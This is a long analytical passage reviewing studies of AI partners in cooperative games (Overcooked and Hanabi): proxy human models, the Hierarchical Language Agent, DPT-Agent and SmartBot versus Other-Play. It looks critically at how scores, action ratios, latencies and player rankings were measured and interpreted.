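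On Counter Circuit, MEP averaged 110 points with the proxies and HSP averaged 107, but HSP scored 21 points more than MEP with people. A research group that relied on proxies would have concluded that HSP's unusual practice partners made no difference on this layout.

Yu and colleagues also wrote simple scripted cooks with extreme habits, which exaggerated HSP's advantage on Distant Tomato. With a script that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 278 and the other partners scored between 16 and 23. The difference disappeared with people, because real players who want points don't cook like that. The proxies had the opposite problem on Counter Circuit, where they were too ordinary to reveal HSP's strength. Neither the proxies nor the script could have predicted that volunteers would rank MEP first on Coordination Ring.

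Tests without people look more reliable in more recent Overcooked studies. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the same new method came first with proxies and with 73 people, although each layout's proxies had learned from only three to five recorded trials. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also reports good results for its method with proxies and with 40 people. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) used unfamiliar AI partners instead of imitators of people, and found the results consistent with those from 40 human players. Such tests seem good enough to identify a clearly better method. They are less trustworthy when two methods are close, as HSP and MEP were on Counter Circuit, and they don't show players' opinions of their partners.

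The study also grouped its human players by habit, according to whether they did something much more or much less often than average, and calculated how each group's score differed from the overall average. A partner may do well on average and still fail the players who have one particular habit. This is difficult to check with proxies, because a narrow set of them might not include that habit.

Some researchers now use language models to supply the missing variety. *CollabBench* (2026) gives several models different personality profiles and has them play as simulated teammates, because records of real players are scarce. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But the shortage of records also makes it hard to check whether real people with those personalities would play that way.

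### Hanabi's proxies

Hanabi has far more records. Dizdarević and colleagues used about 147,600 games from the website hanab.live to build the proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They built two proxies for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. They first trained programs to imitate the recorded moves. In self-play, these imitators lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in most three-player games. The researchers then trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the imitated style. After that, the proxies lost at most 0.34% of their games.

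Entrants register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with the proxies through an online service. They can't download the proxies and train against them. This setup makes results comparable and makes it hard to tune a program for the test. In the first two-player results, a program trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions, averaged 21.0 without using any human data. FCP averaged 14.0, and the proxies averaged 22.8.

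The evidence that the proxies play like people comes from the same kind of records they learned from. In two-player games not used to train the imitators, the proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the plain imitators' did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people do and had about as much information about the cards they played.

Averages like these can hide the loss of rare moves. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each played card should fail if the player took every hint literally, and compared this with how often it did fail. The difference measures how much players infer from a hint beyond its literal content. In one rare convention, playing a card right after a colour hint about a different card, people failed 61 percentage points less often than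 the literal reading predicts. An imitator trained on 1,700 of the challenge's published games showed no such benefit (an estimated −6 points, with a wide margin of error). On the most common convention, playing the newest card just after a colour hint about it, the imitator did about as well as a strong AI player.

Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. Imitators in the study became more faithful with more games, so the official proxies may have kept more of these moves. A proxy could match people's overall rate of hinting and still lack them, though, because moves that make up about 1% of play hardly affect an average.

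Two partners can also score about the same with one proxy and very differently with another. Chirra and colleagues tested partners with the challenge's two-player proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow their own conventions. With the challenge's proxies, a program written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.3 and one trained by off-belief learning averaged 19.7. With Will-Hanabi, the program written by Claude averaged 14.9 and the trained one 5.2. Both kinds of test partner follow conventions from the same community, so a person from that community might play like either one, but someone who learned Hanabi at home might play differently from both. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies is to have people play with them and compare the scores and the players' experiences with those from games between people.

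## A partner that talks: the Hierarchical Language Agent study

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the two phases of the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study but asked for rankings after both phases instead of only the first. They also let people talk to their AI partners. For the scored rounds, they published team scores, behaviour-log measures (action ratios and fire rates) and rankings on six questions, so readers can check each kind of evidence against the other two.

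The partner Liu and colleagues tested, the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), runs on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer language models have long superseded. How well HLA cooked matters little now, but the way they measured it is still useful.

### Orders, fires and a chat window

Their version of Overcooked is busier than the one Carroll and colleagues built. A cook has to chop each vegetable, combine the pieces, cook them for 15 seconds, plate the soup and serve it. Four soups, called Alice, Bob, Cathy and David, use different combinations of onion, lettuce and tomato. Three orders are open at any time, and each expires after 60 or 70 seconds. A soup served in time earns 15 points, or 20 for the David soup, which needs all three vegetables. An expired order takes 5 points off the score. If a cooked soup stays in the pot for 25 seconds, the pot catches fire, and a cook has to spend five seconds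 putting it out.

A round lasts 100 seconds. Ring is a circular kitchen, and Bottleneck forces the cooks through a narrow passage. Partition separates the cooks completely, so neither can finish an order alone. Quick has faster cooks and four open orders at a time.

Players can speak to the AI partner during play, or pause the game and type. A player might say "Chop 3 tomatoes" and later just "one more", and the partner has to work out that this means another chopped tomato.

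### Two language models and a script

HLA has three parts. The Slow Mind, which uses GPT-3.5, interprets the player's messages, checks whether the partner has done what the player asked, and writes the replies. The Fast Mind, a small version of Llama 2, picks the next macro action, a whole subtask such as "Chop Tomato" or "Serve Bob Soup". The Executor is a hand-written script that plans a path and makes the individual moves. A new message goes to both models at once. The Fast Mind first acts on the player's literal words, then switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation when it arrives.

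To find out what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues built three more partners with one part missing:

- The Slow-Mind-Only Agent (SMOA) has no Fast Mind, so GPT-3.5 also chooses the macro actions.
- The Fast-Mind-Only Agent (FMOA) has no Slow Mind, so Llama 2 also handles the conversation.
- The No-Executor Agent has no script, so Llama 2 has to choose every single step.

The No-Executor Agent got stuck beside the tomatoes and missed every order in early tests, so the researchers left it out of the study with people. Two years later, the language models tested in *NestRL* (2026) had similar trouble. They often failed at simple one-cook tasks when they had to choose single moves, so the published results come from a version with higher-level actions.

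Liu and colleagues also tested how well the partners understood requests, using 30 commands on the Quick layout. Ten specified a quantity, ten were hints such as "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", and ten were ambiguous, such as "Cook it again!" after an earlier request. A partner passed a command if it succeeded within 60 seconds in at least three of five attempts. HLA passed all ten quantity commands, nine hints and seven ambiguous commands. One of its failures was "Why are we always short of tomatoes?", which the Slow Mind did not recognise as a request. SMOA passed four quantity commands, six hints and seven ambiguous commands, matching HLA on the ambiguous ones but taking longer over them. FMOA passed six, six and three.

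### Sixty volunteers, ranked answers to six questions

The researchers recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 15 to each layout. Every volunteer played at least one casual round with each of HLA, FMOA and SMOA in the preparation phase, then exactly one round with each in the competition phase.

After each phase, the volunteers ranked the three partners on six questions:

- whether the partner could complete dishes and obtain high scores
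- whether it helped the human complete orders
- how quickly it acted on a command
- whether its messages were correct
- whether its actions matched its messages
- how well it performed overall

One scored round per partner is very little data. Each partner played about 15 scored rounds on a layout here, compared with about 72 in the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study, so a single fire or missed order can noticeably shift an average.

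### How much higher were the scores?

HLA had the highest average team score on every layout.

| Layout | HLA | FMOA | SMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 114.4 | 92.5 | 80.9 |
| Bottleneck | 130.3 | 103.8 | 102.4 |
| Partition | 100.3 | 57.7 | 33.0 |
| Quick | 117.2 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| Average of the four | 115.6 | 81.3 | 69.3 |

Liu and colleagues say HLA scored about 50% higher than the other two agents. It scored 42% higher than FMOA and 67% higher than SMOA, based on the averages in the last row, which are not in the published table. "About 50%" is reasonable for the two together, but it overstates the lead over FMOA, the stronger of the two. That lead ranges from 24% on Ring to 74% on Partition.

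Percentages don't suit this game well because scores can fall below zero. The No-Executor Agent's team, for example, served nothing on Quick and finished with −20. HLA's lead over FMOA on that layout is 65% when scores are measured from zero, but 50% when they are measured from −20. The difference is clearer in points. Teams with HLA earned an average of 34 more points per round than teams with FMOA, which is about two soups.

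Relative to the scores, the differences are largest on Partition, where a human can't make up for a poor partner by doing everything alone. On Bottleneck, FMOA and SMOA score almost the same. Both scores may be close to what a person can get there with little help, but the study has no solo baseline to check this.

Liu and colleagues report no significance test, but the published standard deviations allow a rough one if each average is treated as coming from 15 separate rounds. On all four layouts, HLA's lead over FMOA is 2.6 to 3.1 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FMOA's lead over SMOA is much less certain, and on Bottleneck it is only 1.4 points.

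### Which actions count as valuable

For the competition phase, the researchers calculated a valuable-action ratio for three types of macro action. This is the number of valuable actions of that type divided by all the partner's actions of that type. The definitions depend on the state of the kitchen at one particular moment:

- Chop is valuable if, when the vegetable goes onto the board, an open order that nobody has cooked yet needs it, and no chopped piece is already available for that order.
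- Cook is valuable if, when the ingredients go into an empty pot, there is an open order that nobody has cooked yet.
- Serve is valuable if, when the soup reaches the counter, there is an open order for that soup.

They also calculated a fire rate, the share of rounds in which at least one pot caught fire. This is an error rate for the whole team, since either cook could have saved the soup.

| All layouts together | HLA | FMOA | SMOA |
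|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable Chop | 0.828 | 0.766 | 0.569 |
| Valuable Cook | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.755 |
| Valuable Serve | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.273 |
| Fire rate | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.118 |

The partners rank the same as they do by score, and the ratios suggest why. A slow partner may choose a sensible action but carry it out only after the order has expired or the human has already done the job. SMOA's low Serve ratio fits this explanation.

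The definitions are precise enough for another researcher to apply, but they measure whether an action helps fill the orders, which isn't always what the player wants. Suppose a player expects more tomato orders and asks for three chopped tomatoes in advance. If no open order needs them, a partner that complies lowers its own Chop ratio. HLA was instructed to follow the human even when a request conflicted with the orders, so some of its "useless" chopping may have been at the player's request. In the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study, going along with the player's tomato soup may likewise have lowered the score.

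The definition of Cook seems looser than the other two because, as worded, it requires an uncooked order but does not require the soup to match it. Three or four orders are always open, so nearly any soup would count. Liu and colleagues may have intended a match, since their rules for choosing actions require one.

### The counts behind the ratios

A partner that does very little can still have a high ratio. If it starts one soup correctly and then does nothing for the rest of the round, its ratio is perfect. On Ring, SMOA's Cook ratio is 1.00 and HLA's is 0.98, although teams with SMOA scored 33 points fewer than teams with HLA. Liu and colleagues write that HLA executed the "highest quantity" of valuable actions, but the published figures are only proportions.

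SMOA's Serve ratio on Ring is 0.00, so none of the soups it served there matched an open order. Its teams still averaged 81 points, so the human players must have served every soup that earned points, about five per round.

Some of the missing counts can be estimated from the ratios. SMOA's Serve ratios were 0.00 on Ring, 0.67 on Bottleneck and 0.20 on Quick, with 0.273 overall. The smallest counts that fit all four figures are 0 out of 3, 2 out of 3 and 1 out of 5, for a total of 3 out of 11. Larger counts in the same proportions would also fit. If the smallest counts are right, SMOA served a soup only about once every four or five rounds. How rarely it served then matters more than its overall ratio, which comes from just 11 actions.

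The fire rates of 0.118, 0.059 and 0.029, converted to counts in the same way, match 8, 4 and 2 rounds out of 68. Sixty volunteers playing once with each partner should have produced 60 rounds per partner, but 0.059 of 60 is about 3.5, which isn't a whole number of rounds. Liu and colleagues don't explain where any extra rounds might have come from.

The figures for single layouts agree with these totals. On Partition, the fire rates are consistent with fires in 7 of 15 rounds for SMOA, 2 for FMOA and none for HLA. On Quick, they are consistent with fires in 1 of 20 rounds for SMOA and 2 each for FMOA and HLA. There were no fires on the other two layouts. So seven of SMOA's eight fires happened on Partition, and on Quick it may have had fewer fires than HLA. HLA's overall fire rate is half of FMOA's, but the difference is probably two rounds.

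### Rankings after free play and after scored play

The volunteers ranked HLA first, FMOA second and SMOA third on all six questions, in both phases. For overall performance, HLA's preference margin over each of the others was more than 0.30, and its margin over SMOA reached 0.50 in the competition phase. FMOA's margin over SMOA was around 0.30.

If all 60 volunteers ranked the partners without ties, a margin of 0.50 means that 45 preferred HLA and 15 preferred SMOA. A quarter of the players would therefore have ranked SMOA higher after the scored rounds, even though its teams earned far fewer points on average. The published account doesn't describe these players or give their scores.

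The volunteers ranked the partners in the same order in both phases. The growth in HLA's lead over SMOA is harder to explain, because by the second ranking the volunteers had a different goal, more practice and a competitive result with each partner. Even the first ranking may partly reflect points, since the running score was on screen during play. The first of the six questions also asked directly about obtaining high scores, so its answers were likely to agree with the scoreboard.

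HLA may have been better in every respect, or the volunteers may have formed one general opinion of each partner and repeated it in their answers to all six questions. The answers about messages give some reason to suspect the second explanation.

### Seven seconds is a long time in a kitchen

The volunteers preferred FMOA to SMOA by about 0.20 on whether the messages were correct. This is odd, because SMOA used the stronger language model for its messages and had passed seven of the tests with ambiguous commands, while FMOA had passed three. FMOA also mentioned a burning pot in one test when nothing was on fire, and in another it said a soup was almost ready after the team had served it.

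Based on the volunteers' comments, Liu and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to SMOA's slowness. In the competition phase, HLA took an average of 0.97 seconds from a command to its next macro action, compared with 3.03 seconds for FMOA and 6.90 seconds for SMOA.

A partner's slowness could lower its ranking for accuracy in two ways. Players may mark an irritating partner down on everything, including things it does well. Or its messages may have been wrong by the time they arrived, because the kitchen can change in seven seconds, in which case the players judged accuracy correctly. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving different players the same partner with different delays, but the partners in this study also differed in language model and choice of actions.

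Delay doesn't obviously explain why HLA's lead over SMOA grew between the phases, because the gap between their average delays shrank. In the preparation phase, HLA averaged 1.88 seconds and SMOA 9.20, a gap of 7.3 seconds. In the competition phase, the gap was 5.9 seconds. The preparation-phase averages are also unreliable, since SMOA's delays had a standard deviation of almost 19 seconds, probably because some volunteers had poor network connections.

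HLA's own figure of 0.97 seconds makes it look a little faster at acting on players' messages than it was. The figure measures the time to the Fast Mind's first macro action, which it chooses before the Slow Mind has interpreted the message. In the competition phase, that first action differed from the one HLA chose after interpretation about 16% of the time, and in those cases it was probably not what the player had meant.

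The study also reports a much smaller delay, 0.08 seconds per single move, from tests without volunteers. For HLA, FMOA and SMOA, this is the wait for a macro action divided by the number of moves in it. If a player waits one second for the partner to start and it then makes a dozen moves, the delay averages about 0.08 seconds per move, but the player has still waited a full second. Researchers who report "decision time" need to say whether they mean the wait for a macro action or the average per move. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for instance, gives the average time per decision next to the team reward. The partners in those games were other programs, so the figures can't show how much delay a person will tolerate.

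### Rules that choose the actions and rules that grade them

HLA doesn't leave the choice of macro action entirely to its language model. For each available action *a*, it calculates

log P(a) + αV(a)

and carries out the action with the highest total. P(a) is the probability that the Fast Mind gives to the action, and V(a) is a value that the researchers wrote into the program by hand. Serving a soup has a value of 0 if nobody has ordered it and between 0.58 and 1 if somebody has. Chopping a vegetable has a value of 0.5 if it is needed and 0 otherwise. The weight α is larger when the player has no unfinished request, so the hand-written values count for more then.

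In the main text, Liu and colleagues define a valuable action as one with a positive utility value when the partner carries it out. The exact definitions used for the logs closely resemble the rules behind V(a). HLA's Serve ratio of 1.000 is therefore partly a product of its design, because the program favours serving soups that have been ordered and the log records whether the served soups had been ordered. The ratio still shows that HLA reached the counter in time, which the rule alone could not ensure.

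The other partners didn't have the same help. FMOA used the hand-written values, but with α fixed at the setting HLA uses while a request is unfinished, so the values always had the weaker influence. SMOA didn't use them at all, because the formula needs probabilities that GPT-3.5 didn't make available. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by having GPT-3.5 estimate the probabilities itself, but SMOA's delay then rose from 4.2 to 6.2 seconds, and its average score in a test without commands fell from 1 to −14. Leaving the values out was the fairer choice, but part of HLA's advantage in the logs may still come from the researchers' knowledge of the game.

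Testing a partner with the hand-written values and the Executor but no language model would have shown how large that part was. Silent players in particular might have found such a partner nearly as good as the full agent.

Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they randomised the order of the partners. If HLA usually came last, practice could account for some of its 34-point lead, though probably not all of it.

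### HLA with the chat turned off

Another research group, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), later tested HLA with people on three of the same layouts. *DPMT* introduces their own partner, which uses a large language model to infer what the human knows, how they like to work and what they intend to do next. The 30 participants played 90-second rounds with four partners in random order. After finishing each layout, they rated all four on five-point Likert items about the partner's ability, how fluently they worked together and how well the partner understood them.

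| Average rating out of 5 | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner | 4.07 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| New partner with a different language model | 3.51 | 3.73 | 3.89 |
| HLA | 3.09 | 2.78 | 3.22 |
| New partner without its model of the human | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.04 |

HLA ranked first of three in the original study and third of four in the later one. These results are compatible because HLA's original rivals were weakened versions of itself. The later study also allowed no communication, so HLA received no commands. Since much of its design exists to interpret commands, the low ratings are weak evidence of how people would like it with the chat turned on.

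Neither study shows how much talking helps. In the original study, volunteers could stay silent, and at least one did throughout the scored rounds. Comparing HLA with and without chat, using the same players, would have shown this.

### Ranking ability and preference separately: DPT-Agent

Participants in the HLA study answered six questions covering ability and helpfulness, but were never simply asked which partner they would rather play with. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rank the partners separately by ability to collaborate and by personal preference.

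DPT-Agent is a partner that acts without waiting for instructions. A script keeps it cooking constantly. In the background, a language model reviews the game so far and writes down what it infers about the human's habits and what the partner should do differently. The model then writes short pieces of code that change the script's priorities. For example, if the human keeps preparing beef, the code can send the partner to chop lettuce and assemble burgers.

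This design makes delay less damaging because the partner keeps acting while the language model works. In tests with scripted partners, a standard framework called ReAct, in which the language model reasons in text before it acts, scored −43 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and took about 39 seconds per decision. DPT-Agent scored 55 with the same model and took about 36 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 university students for the human study and kept data from 68 after removing incomplete records and players who had hardly taken part. Each student played on one of two layouts with four partners in random order, playing two consecutive rounds of about two minutes with each. The partners were DPT-Agent, a version of it that made no inferences about the human, ReAct, and Reflexion, a framework in which the model also writes notes on its failures. All four used GPT-4o-mini and the same kind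 of script. The students weren't told which partner was which and identified them by hat colour. They ranked each partner after their second round with it and could revise the rankings at the end.

The rankings are point totals, with four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last place. The contribution rate is the partner's share of the necessary steps in the burgers the team served. A beef burger has five such steps. If the partner cooked the beef and added the beef and the bread, while the human fetched the plate and served, the partner's rate for that burger would be 0.6.

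| | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without inferences | DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New Counter Circuit (36 players)** | | | | |
| Team score | 99.0 | 97.8 | 103.2 | 111.5 |
| Contribution rate | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ability, points | 88 | 79 | 86 | 107 |
| Preference, points | 88 | 80 | 91 | 101 |
| **New Asymmetric Advantages (32 players)** | | | | |
| Team score | 115.0 | 119.7 | 152.0 | 160.6 |
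| Contribution rate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Ability, points | 65 | 78 | 94 | 83 |
| Preference, points | 63 | 73 | 95 | 89 |

On New Counter Circuit, DPT-Agent had the highest score and players ranked it first on both questions. On New Asymmetric Advantages it again had the highest score, but players ranked the version without inferences above it on both questions. That version had the higher contribution rate, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a partner that does more of the work.

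This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The contribution rates differ by only 0.03, and their standard errors are 0.02 and 0.03. The difference in preference is six points, and it would disappear if three of the 32 players who ranked the two partners next to each other reversed their order. The two versions' scores are also too close to separate, because they differ by eight or nine points on both layouts and each average has a standard error of five to eight points. Zhang and colleagues describe the inferences as a significant improvement in collaboration with people, but the published averages don't establish that. Both versions' lead over ReAct and Reflexion on New Asymmetric Advantages is much clearer.

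The partners ranked similarly on ability and preference. On New Asymmetric Advantages, all four were in the same order on both. On New Counter Circuit, only the middle two swapped places, with ReAct two points ahead of the version without inferences on ability and three points behind it on preference. Players may like the partners they consider capable, or they may not distinguish much between ability and preference when they answer both questions at the same time.

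*CoWork-X* (2026) uses DPT-Agent's kitchen to test AI teams without people. It pairs two copies of an AI cook and records the score, the delay and the amount of text that the language models process.

Like the HLA study, Zhang and colleagues' study didn't pair people with a partner that ran on the script alone. In their tests with a single cook, the script alone scored 65 and the best of the many language-model versions scored 60. The script may not adapt to people as well as DPT-Agent does, but without games between the script and human players, it isn't clear how much the language model improved the partner.

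## Hanabi in 2021: equal scores, unequal preferences

Players in some of the Overcooked studies preferred one AI partner to another that scored just as well. Siu and colleagues found a stronger example in Hanabi. Their 29 players had similar scores with two partners, a hand-written program called SmartBot and a trained one called Other-Play, but clearly preferred SmartBot. The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and be preferred.

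### A program with rules and a program trained for strangers

SmartBot follows rules that its programmer, Arthur O'Dwyer, wrote by hand. One rule is to favour playing cards that SmartBot can identify without its partner knowing, which can save the partner a hint. SmartBot averages 23.0 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, the best self-play score of any rule-based Hanabi program at the time. Siu and colleagues found no earlier tests of it with unfamiliar programs or with people.

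Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error process behind self-play. Its developers, Hu and colleagues, wanted a partner that could play with strangers, so they made one change to ordinary self-play. In every training game, the card colours were randomly relabelled for each of the two copies separately, so one copy's red might be the other's blue. A private rule such as "a hint about blue means play your second card" stops working because the copy giving the hint and the copy receiving it see different colours.

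The change helped programs play with each other. The twelve Other-Play models averaged 22.07 overall in cross-play, compared with 17.65 for the same models without the relabelling. It also helped with people. The 20 board game club members who averaged 9.15 points with a self-play program averaged 15.75 with Other-Play, which scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks. But 45% of its games ended with all lives lost. If lost games counted as zero, as in the published rules, its average could have been at most 13.75.

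Siu and colleagues chose Other-Play because it had the best cross-play score on record and was trained to play with unfamiliar partners. They expected it to score better with people than SmartBot, and people to like it more for that reason. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, said in a news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the team worked, that "generally we'll like something better if we do well."

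### Six games and nine surveys

Each player joined by video call for a session of one and a half to two and a half hours. After a practice game to get used to the interface, the player played three games with one partner and then three with the other. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the partners and didn't tell players which was which. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50, so players had some reason to care about points.

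After each game, players rated 12 statements, shown in random order, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven were favourable, such as "I feel comfortable playing with this agent", and five were unfavourable, such as "I do not trust the agent." After each block, players filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, but the paper omits the results for lack of space. At the end, players answered eight questions directly comparing the two partners, including which they preferred, trusted more and understood better.

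In this design, players rate their first partner before they meet the second, so those ratings can't reflect a comparison between the two. In the final questions, players compare both partners from memory, after up to two hours of play.

### How equal were the scores?

Siu and colleagues analysed the scores with a regression model that included the partner, the player's self-rated experience, the block and the game's position within the block. The model also accounted for differences in skill between players. They found no significant difference in scores between the partners (p = 0.709). Scores were higher in the second block (p = 0.009), by an estimated 5.3 points, though this may not be the simple average gain because the model contains several overlapping effects. Scores also tended to rise from game to game within a block, but this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.061).

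The researchers describe both increases as people adapting their play over time. The partner changed between the blocks, so the gain in the second block can't come from getting to know one partner. Players must have learned something more general, such as how to use the interface or how to play Hanabi with a program.

A p value of 0.709 doesn't show that the two partners were equally good. The estimate for the block has a standard error of about 2 points, and if the estimate for the partner is about as uncertain, a real difference of three points per game in either direction would fit the data. To show that scores are equal, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Siu and colleagues didn't do this. They correctly write in their results that the data do not support Other-Play under-performing SmartBot,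 but in their conclusion they write of "similar scores".

The decks added to the uncertainty. Some shuffles make a perfect score impossible, and Siu and colleagues let the decks vary freely, so one partner may have had easier cards than the other. They did this because they saw a weakness in the earlier test with people, which they say used only two decks. Hu and colleagues, who ran that test, report 20 decks and used each one with both programs. Siu and colleagues could have removed much of this noise by doing the same.

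If SmartBot really was a few points better, that alone might explain why players preferred it, so individual players' results are more informative than the average. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot when asked which partner they preferred. The player with the highest total over all six games also preferred SmartBot, with a rating one step from the extreme.

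| Player | First partner | Points in three games with Other-Play | Points in three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 |
| Participant 2 (highest total) | Other-Play | 68 | 54 |

Four participants scored much higher with Other-Play but preferred SmartBot. One of them, Participant 20, averaged more than 23 points per game with Other-Play and fewer than 12 with SmartBot. Practice can't explain the difference in scores, because three of the four played with SmartBot second, when scores were generally higher.

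These four stand out because of their high scores, so they don't show how common such preferences were. Among the ten players with the largest gaps between their two totals, six had done better with Other-Play and four with SmartBot. A fuller test would compare the score gap with the strength of preference across all 29 players. Still, the four high-scoring cases are better evidence than the non-significant average that preferences don't always follow scores.

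### Ratings after each game and at the end

On seven of the eight final questions, the average answer favoured SmartBot, and all seven results remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also considered it more reliable, better at Hanabi and better at understanding the game. The laboratory's news article reports that all 29 players clearly preferred SmartBot, but the published tests only concern the average answer, so they don't show that every player agreed.

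The ratings after each game are less one-sided. The partner by itself significantly affected ratings on only two of the 12 statements, about teamwork and comfort. On five statements, including those two, the partner's effect depended on the player's experience. The table compares the two sets of answers on the topics they share.

| Subject | Ratings after each game | Final comparison |
|---|---|---|
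| Trust | no significant difference | SmartBot |
| Reliability | no significant difference between partners | SmartBot |
| How well the partner plays | no significant difference between partners | SmartBot |
| Understanding the partner | difference depends on experience | SmartBot |
| Being understood by the partner | difference depends on experience | SmartBot |

The abstract's claim that players preferred SmartBot on nearly all subjective measures holds for the final comparison but not for the ratings after each game. A direct comparison picks up small differences more easily, because a player who gives both partners a 3 for trust can still say which they trusted slightly less. It may also exaggerate those differences, if players first decide which partner they liked and then answer every question to match. The volunteers who ranked the Hierarchical Language Agent first on all six questions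 may have done the same.

The final question on workload was the only one without a clear result, and the players' comments suggest why. Some found Other-Play less demanding because they had given up on it. After several hints had gone unused, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A low workload normally counts in a partner's favour, so a researcher who saw only the number would have missed that, for these players, it was a sign that teamwork had broken down.

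Players' ratings also correlated only weakly with the score. The correlation was 0.275 for agreement with "The team is playing well" and 0.280 for "This game went well", so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in these ratings. Players may have been allowing for bad shuffles, since a team can play well and still score poorly. Their ratings of their own play and of their partner's play did not correlate significantly with the score.

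### A red 2 and two hints

The players complained mostly about hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one said of Other-Play. According to the laboratory's article, another got a headache from the stress, and a third thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable and that Other-Play knew the rules but didn't make moves that fitted with a team.

For example, suppose the red 1 is on the table and the AI partner's third card is a red 2, its only red card. The human spends a token to say, "Your third card is red." In *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), O'Dwyer describes a convention that people find highly intuitive, that a hint about one specific card probably means "play it right now". But the AI partner discards a different card, and it plays the red 2 only after the human spends a second token to say that the card is a 2.

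The team has lost a hint and a turn, but it may still finish with the same score, because teams don't always run out of hints. Even if the partner had discarded the red 2, the deck contains another copy. The red stack would stop at 1, limiting the final score to 21, only if the team lost both copies. But the human has seen the partner ignore a clear hint and doesn't know whether the next one will work.

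Hu and colleagues' description of their programs makes this kind of misunderstanding plausible. One of their Other-Play models tended to use a colour hint either to tell its partner to save the card or as the first half of a message that a number hint would complete. They considered this unusual among experienced players but easy to understand. A player who expects a colour hint to mean "play" will still misread it, and the program may well misread the player's hints in turn, by assuming they follow its own convention. Siu and colleagues used a model trained with an extra task, so its habits may differ from the ones described here.

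Relabelling the colours also can't remove every private convention. A rule that any colour hint means "play your fifth card" works whatever the colours are called, and Hu and colleagues found such a rule in one model. Siu and colleagues mention it as a possible source of confusion, but they describe it as a signal to discard the fifth card. Either way, a human would need many more games to work out the rule than the three each player had.

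Siu and colleagues also point out that Other-Play training assumes partners that have themselves trained to play with strangers. Human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards, but they could do neither with this partner.

This explanation of the dislike is likely, but the study didn't test it. The published analysis covers scores and survey answers and doesn't count moves. The behaviour logs could have shown how often each partner played a card after a hint about it, or discarded a card it had enough information to play. If Other-Play did no worse than SmartBot on these counts, the explanation would be wrong. The researchers suggest adding such measures in future work, along with a filter to stop trained programs from making obvious mistakes.

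In the laboratory's article, Allen proposed a different experiment, in which players could ask the program why it had made a move. Allen expects they would trust it more, even though its decisions would be the same. This would separate the quality of the moves from how well people can understand them. The comparison of SmartBot and Other-Play can't do that because the two programs differ in both.

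### Nineteen experienced players and one program of each kind

Siu and colleagues counted 19 of the 29 players as experts because they rated their experience with Hanabi 6 or 7 out of 7. They counted the other 10 as novices, so even a player who chose 5 would count as a novice. On the five statements where experience affected the comparison, experts rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot.

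The difference between the groups is probably real, but the published tests make it look more certain than it is. They treat the 87 ratings of Other-Play as independent, although each of the 29 players gave three. If every player had given the same rating three times, the correct t values would be smaller by a factor of about 1.7. The t value for "The team is playing well" would then fall from 3.6 to about 2, which is the usual significance threshold for 29 people. The t values for the other four statements would still be around 3.

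Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. As support, they note that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot but not in games with Other-Play. This is weak evidence, because the two correlations (0.247 and 0.188) are far too close to tell apart with fewer than 90 games per partner. The p value of 0.0023 given for SmartBot also seems to have a misplaced decimal point, since a correlation of 0.247 in that many games gives a p value of about 0.02.

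An invited group of mostly experienced players could therefore have produced a stronger preference for SmartBot than a broader group would have. With 10 novices, the study provides little evidence about beginners, except that they didn't dislike Other-Play as much as the experts did. It also doesn't show whether people would have come to like Other-Play over time. Ratings sometimes changed with the block and the game, but the researchers left those effects out of their published table.

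Siu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested few players because a researcher had to run each session, and few programs because the code for many Hanabi programs wasn't available. Experience was hard to measure objectively, since a Hanabi score always depends on the partner. They also say that results from Hanabi should be applied to other settings with care, because the game strictly limits communication and ties each player's success closely to the other's moves. Allen also warned against extending the findings to games the team hadn't tested, in TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021).

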